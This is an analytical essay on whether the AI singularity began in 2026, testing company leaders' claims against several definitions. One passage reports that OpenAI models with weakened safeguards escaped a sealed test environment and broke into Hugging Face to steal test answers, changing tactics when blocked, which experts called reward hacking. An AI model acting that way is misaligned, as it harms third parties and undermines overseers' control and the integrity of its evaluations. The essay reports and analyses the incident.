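The word need not imply a good outcome, either. Wood borrows the science-fiction writer David Brin's distinction between a positive singularity, in which people can take part in spectacular advances without compulsion, and a negative one, in which progress becomes a form of self-destruction. Both would be breaks in history, so Bostrom's complaint about utopian overtones concerns how people have used the word and doesn't show that the idea is utopian.

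If the definitions' shared claim of a break in history justifies the word, though, then the simplest definition, the arrival of general AI, should be rejected. A general AI that never improved and was too expensive to use would not cause such a break. Wood's definition avoids this problem by requiring both a radical break and a certain kind of machine. Danaylov, who collected seventeen definitions, concluded that people use the term to show, or to hide, their own ignorance of what is coming.

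The word "singularity" seems good enough for a general conversation about whether such a break lies ahead, but it is a poor term for a forecast. According to the publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book, superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, but only the merger of people with machines by 2045 is "the Singularity". Suppose two people bet on whether the singularity will happen by 2045, and a superintelligent machine appears in 2044 but nobody has merged with it. The person who bet that it would happen has already won under Vinge's definition, but the bet is still open under Kurzweil's.

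## Whether the singularity has begun

In 2026 several leaders of AI and technology companies said that the singularity had already begun. Their claims are a real case for applying the five definitions, although the speakers did not all mean the same thing.

### What company leaders said

The claim that the singularity has begun goes back to June 2025, when Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He described something milder than most people mean by a takeoff. Scientists were telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI companies could use their own systems to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was different from an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder becoming routine, and thought people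 in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he believed general AI had effectively been achieved, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. But he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* In May Demis Hassabis ended a Google keynote by saying that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he thought general AI was possible within five years. He was therefore describing something that was close but had not yet arrived.

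Elon Musk and Altman were less cautious. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". On 22 July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Three days later, Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". OpenAI had just disclosed a security breach. It had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and the models escaped from the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

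More people made the claim in the following months. According to Kahn, the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund that there was now "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Musk went further on 22 November, two days after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived.

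### General AI and superintelligence

Whether general AI has arrived depends on the threshold. Huang's claim that it has is right by the lowest thresholds but wrong by any that requires the full range of an adult's abilities, because current models still learn poorly from experience. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in The Decoder that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

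The Week quotes Bostrom as saying that using a current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". An employer could test this comparison by giving the same job to an AI and a group of new staff for six months, with no updates to the AI from its developer, and measuring how much each improved after the first week. Bostrom's objection would stand if the staff started behind and finished ahead, but it would fail if the AI improved as much as they did.

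Musk's claim about superintelligence is harder to defend. The best support for it comes from Altman's 2025 suggestion that an AI able to make scientific discoveries that people cannot make on their own would start to feel like superintelligence (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof comes close to meeting that test. But a mathematician worked on it with Claude, and the earlier failures do not show that people could never have succeeded.

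Yann LeCun replied to Musk that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* gives his examples. No car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. One reader fairly objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, but LeCun had also mentioned the billions of hours of driving data available to the machines.

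Driving is partly a physical skill, and several definitions of general AI leave physical skills out. AI's poor writing and judgement are stronger evidence against Musk's claim, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. By that definition, superintelligence has not arrived, although AI may be superhuman at finding proofs.

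### Loss of foresight

The Hugging Face breach surprised people. Shivam reports that the models took about 17,600 actions over several days and changed tactics whenever something blocked them. According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, OpenAI identified its own agent only days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Investigators could explain this accident afterwards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called it reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the testers did not intend. Jon Crowcroft, also at Cambridge, told Live Science that the test environment wasn't properly sealed. Neither explanation involves a mind that people cannot understand. Vinge expected the trigger for the singularity to surprise even the researchers involved, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*,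 but most accidents surprise the people involved.

Mathematics offers better evidence. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, and Kahn reports that mathematicians expected to need months, perhaps years, to work through them. So far, mathematicians just have a lot left to read. If the best of them spent years on a computer-checked proof, with an AI explaining it, and still could not see why it worked, that would be evidence of Vinge's strong superhumanity.

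In his 2025 essay, Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to work out novel insights, and it did. This single correct forecast is weak evidence that humanity had not yet passed a prediction horizon when he made it.

### An intelligence explosion

The claim that the singularity has begun fails most clearly if it means an intelligence explosion, partly because the forecasts of people making the claim count against it. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral. Altman had recently suggested that AI could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which implies that it was not doing so in July 2026.

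Clark's dates are similar. In May, Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people might soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor, which would start recursive self-improvement. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reports that he thought this could happen by the end of 2028. His October announcement does not contradict this, because he was using a different definition. Kahn says Clark took the singularity to be the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace.

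Shivam quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who made the general objection that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

Model release dates show how rapid progress can be mistaken for a singularity. Shivam gives the gaps between successive frontier models from Anthropic as 444 days, 186 days and 73 days. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued, the next gap would have been 29 days, and infinitely many releases would have followed within seven weeks. Instead, the average gap in 2026 was about 60 days. Even the shrinking gaps were weak evidence, because companies choose version numbers partly for marketing.

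METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace is better evidence, but it falls well short of a standard in Altman's own essay. Doubling the pace means doing two years of research in one, whereas Altman wrote that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if AI let people do a decade of research in a year, or in a month.

Economists and commentators disagree about what comes next. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues instead that AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.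 The comparison works better for small improvements that a computer can score than for deciding which expensive experiment to run.

Klainerman compares self-improving AI to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another, and he thinks AI that improves particular components under human direction is similarly far from a self-sustaining process. The analogy is weak because an incomplete cell does nothing, whereas partly automated research already produces better models, with people doing the rest. That makes gradual progress towards full automation easier than Klainerman suggests, though it does not show that anyone has reached it.

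If several generations of AI designed and trained their successors without human researchers, and each made at least as large an improvement as the last in less time, that would be strong evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun. The process could still stall before reaching superintelligence.

### Faster technological change

The claim that the singularity has begun is most plausible under Kurzweil's 2005 definition, a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled, and that sign-ups rose 50% in a year. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had earned at the same stage.

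However, Stripe's customers are not typical of the economy. In national data, the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20% growth in one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. Some founders may instead have started a firm because they could not find a job, and the count alone does not distinguish them from those who did so because of AI agents.

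Even very high growth forecasts fall short of the threshold economists have used for an economic singularity. In his lecture, Clark discussed an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 9.4% a year, less than half of Nordhaus's 20% threshold.

Altman's forecast for the 2030s also fits poorly with Kurzweil's definition. He expects the decade to be wildly different in some very important ways, but perhaps not in "the most important ways". If people still love their families and swim in lakes, as he predicts, someone could reasonably deny that human life had been transformed, as Kurzweil's definition requires.

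This definition leaves the question open. Fast change in software and mathematics is consistent with being in such a period, but nobody can yet tell whether the change will spread to the rest of life or prove irreversible. Sustained growth above Nordhaus's threshold would be strong evidence that the singularity has begun. If growth stayed near 2% through the 2030s and daily life changed no faster than it did in the 2010s, the people who announced the singularity in 2026 would have been wrong.

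### Merger and consciousness

Hardly anyone claims that a transition to deeper consciousness has begun. Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and placed brain–computer links in the future, while Kurzweil expects the merger to begin in the 2030s.

Kurzweil sometimes uses a looser idea of expanding the mind. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language into machines and that this expands who they are. In that sense the merger is under way, but it arguably started with the invention of writing, and it involves no change in experience.

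In the same article, experts differ widely on whether machines have any experience. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says flatly that AIs are not conscious. Even if Shevlin's expectation came true, any experiences a machine had might be no deeper than people's. A working high-capacity brain link would at least let researchers test shared thoughts and new senses.

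### Disputes about facts and about the word

One way to find out whether two people disagree about facts is to have them argue without the word "singularity". Altman and Russell would then have little to argue about, since both accept that AI is improving quickly and that it does not yet do most of OpenAI's research. Musk and LeCun would also agree about the Riemann proof and the limits of robots, and would differ mainly over whether an AI needs physical skills to count as superintelligent.

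The argument over the breach is also partly about the meaning of words. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman because the breach showed that AI had "slipped from our control". The economist Ajay Agrawal told the same publication that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. Both statements could be true, since a system can be out of human control without wanting anything.

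Another critic, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, does require an AI to have wants. He said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that a singularity would need an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the OpenAI models had done neither. None of the five definitions strictly requires this. A machine could start an intelligence explosion because its owners told it to, and Good expected to give such instructions.

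Other disagreements would remain under the ban. TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity has begun, and both take self-improvement as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley, an investor and writer, says it has, because Claude will design and write the next version of Claude with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, disagrees that it has started. They differ on how much the people at Anthropic still contribute, which the company could largely settle by publishing its records. Patel's dispute with Garicano and Imas is also factual, because further data on the returns to AI research would favour one side.

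Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully separates the factual disputes into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed, so a sceptic can accept every direction and dispute only the speeds. The single question "Has it begun?" tends to obscure this distinction.

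### Whether anyone would notice

Bostrom told Business Insider that people living through the start of the singularity may be unable to tell when it happens. Someone falling into a black hole can cross the event horizon without noticing any change. If the singularity is like this, the ordinariness of life in 2026 is not evidence that it has not begun.

A traveller who notices nothing when crossing a black hole's horizon can still use general relativity to calculate the moment of crossing from the black hole's mass and the distance to its centre. There is no comparable theory for AI that would let anyone calculate, from a company's chips, staff and models, the point after which people can no longer turn back.

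The comparison also concerns the future, because nothing inside an event horizon ever gets out. Likewise, humanity has passed a point of no return only if nothing it does from now on could reverse the process. Stopping AI development and keeping it stopped would show that humanity had not passed that point. OpenAI shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, and in July more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development, which they evidently thought was still possible.

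A failed attempt to stop would be less conclusive. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, said that no single developer was willing to stop on its own. If governments tried to arrange a pause and failed, the cause might be rivalry between companies or countries, which people might later overcome, rather than anything the machines had done. So a definition based on an unnoticeable crossing can be tested mainly by a successful pause, and an observer who never sees one cannot say when the crossing took place.

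Altman's gradual version is harder to test. He described progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But such a curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off, so its shape gives no reason to call July 2026 "the moment" rather than July 2016. He also expects wonders to become routine, which lets him count both a surprising advance and the public's indifference to it as signs of the singularity. To make the claim testable, he would have to name a rate of progress and a date.

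### Who gains from a loose definition

Companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in the word "singularity", which suggests enormous importance but commits them to nothing measurable. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which tied research news even more closely to finance. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* reports that investors pushed the shares 17% above the offer price. The Riemann proof was announced the next day. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* says that Musk was answering a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree that a 19th-century question about the zeros of a function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company.

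"Recursive self-improvement" has similar commercial uses. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the company Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May, and cites a complaint in TechCrunch that businesses were applying the term to ordinary automated coding. The newspaper adds that people warning about AI also stretch the term, because their warning is more urgent if the process has already started than if it might start in 2028.

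Russell rejects the suggestion that such warnings are a way to raise share prices. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he points out that Altman warned of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology shares to own, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It is weaker evidence that the singularity has begun, because a sincere person can still choose the definition that makes a claim easiest to defend.

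Sceptics can exploit loose definitions too. If they never say what would count as the start of the singularity, they can answer each new achievement by pointing to something AI still does badly, and there will probably be something for a long time. Altman's forecast for March 2028 is more useful than his remark on the podcast because, if OpenAI publishes enough about how it works, outsiders will be able to check how much of its research is being done by AI by then.
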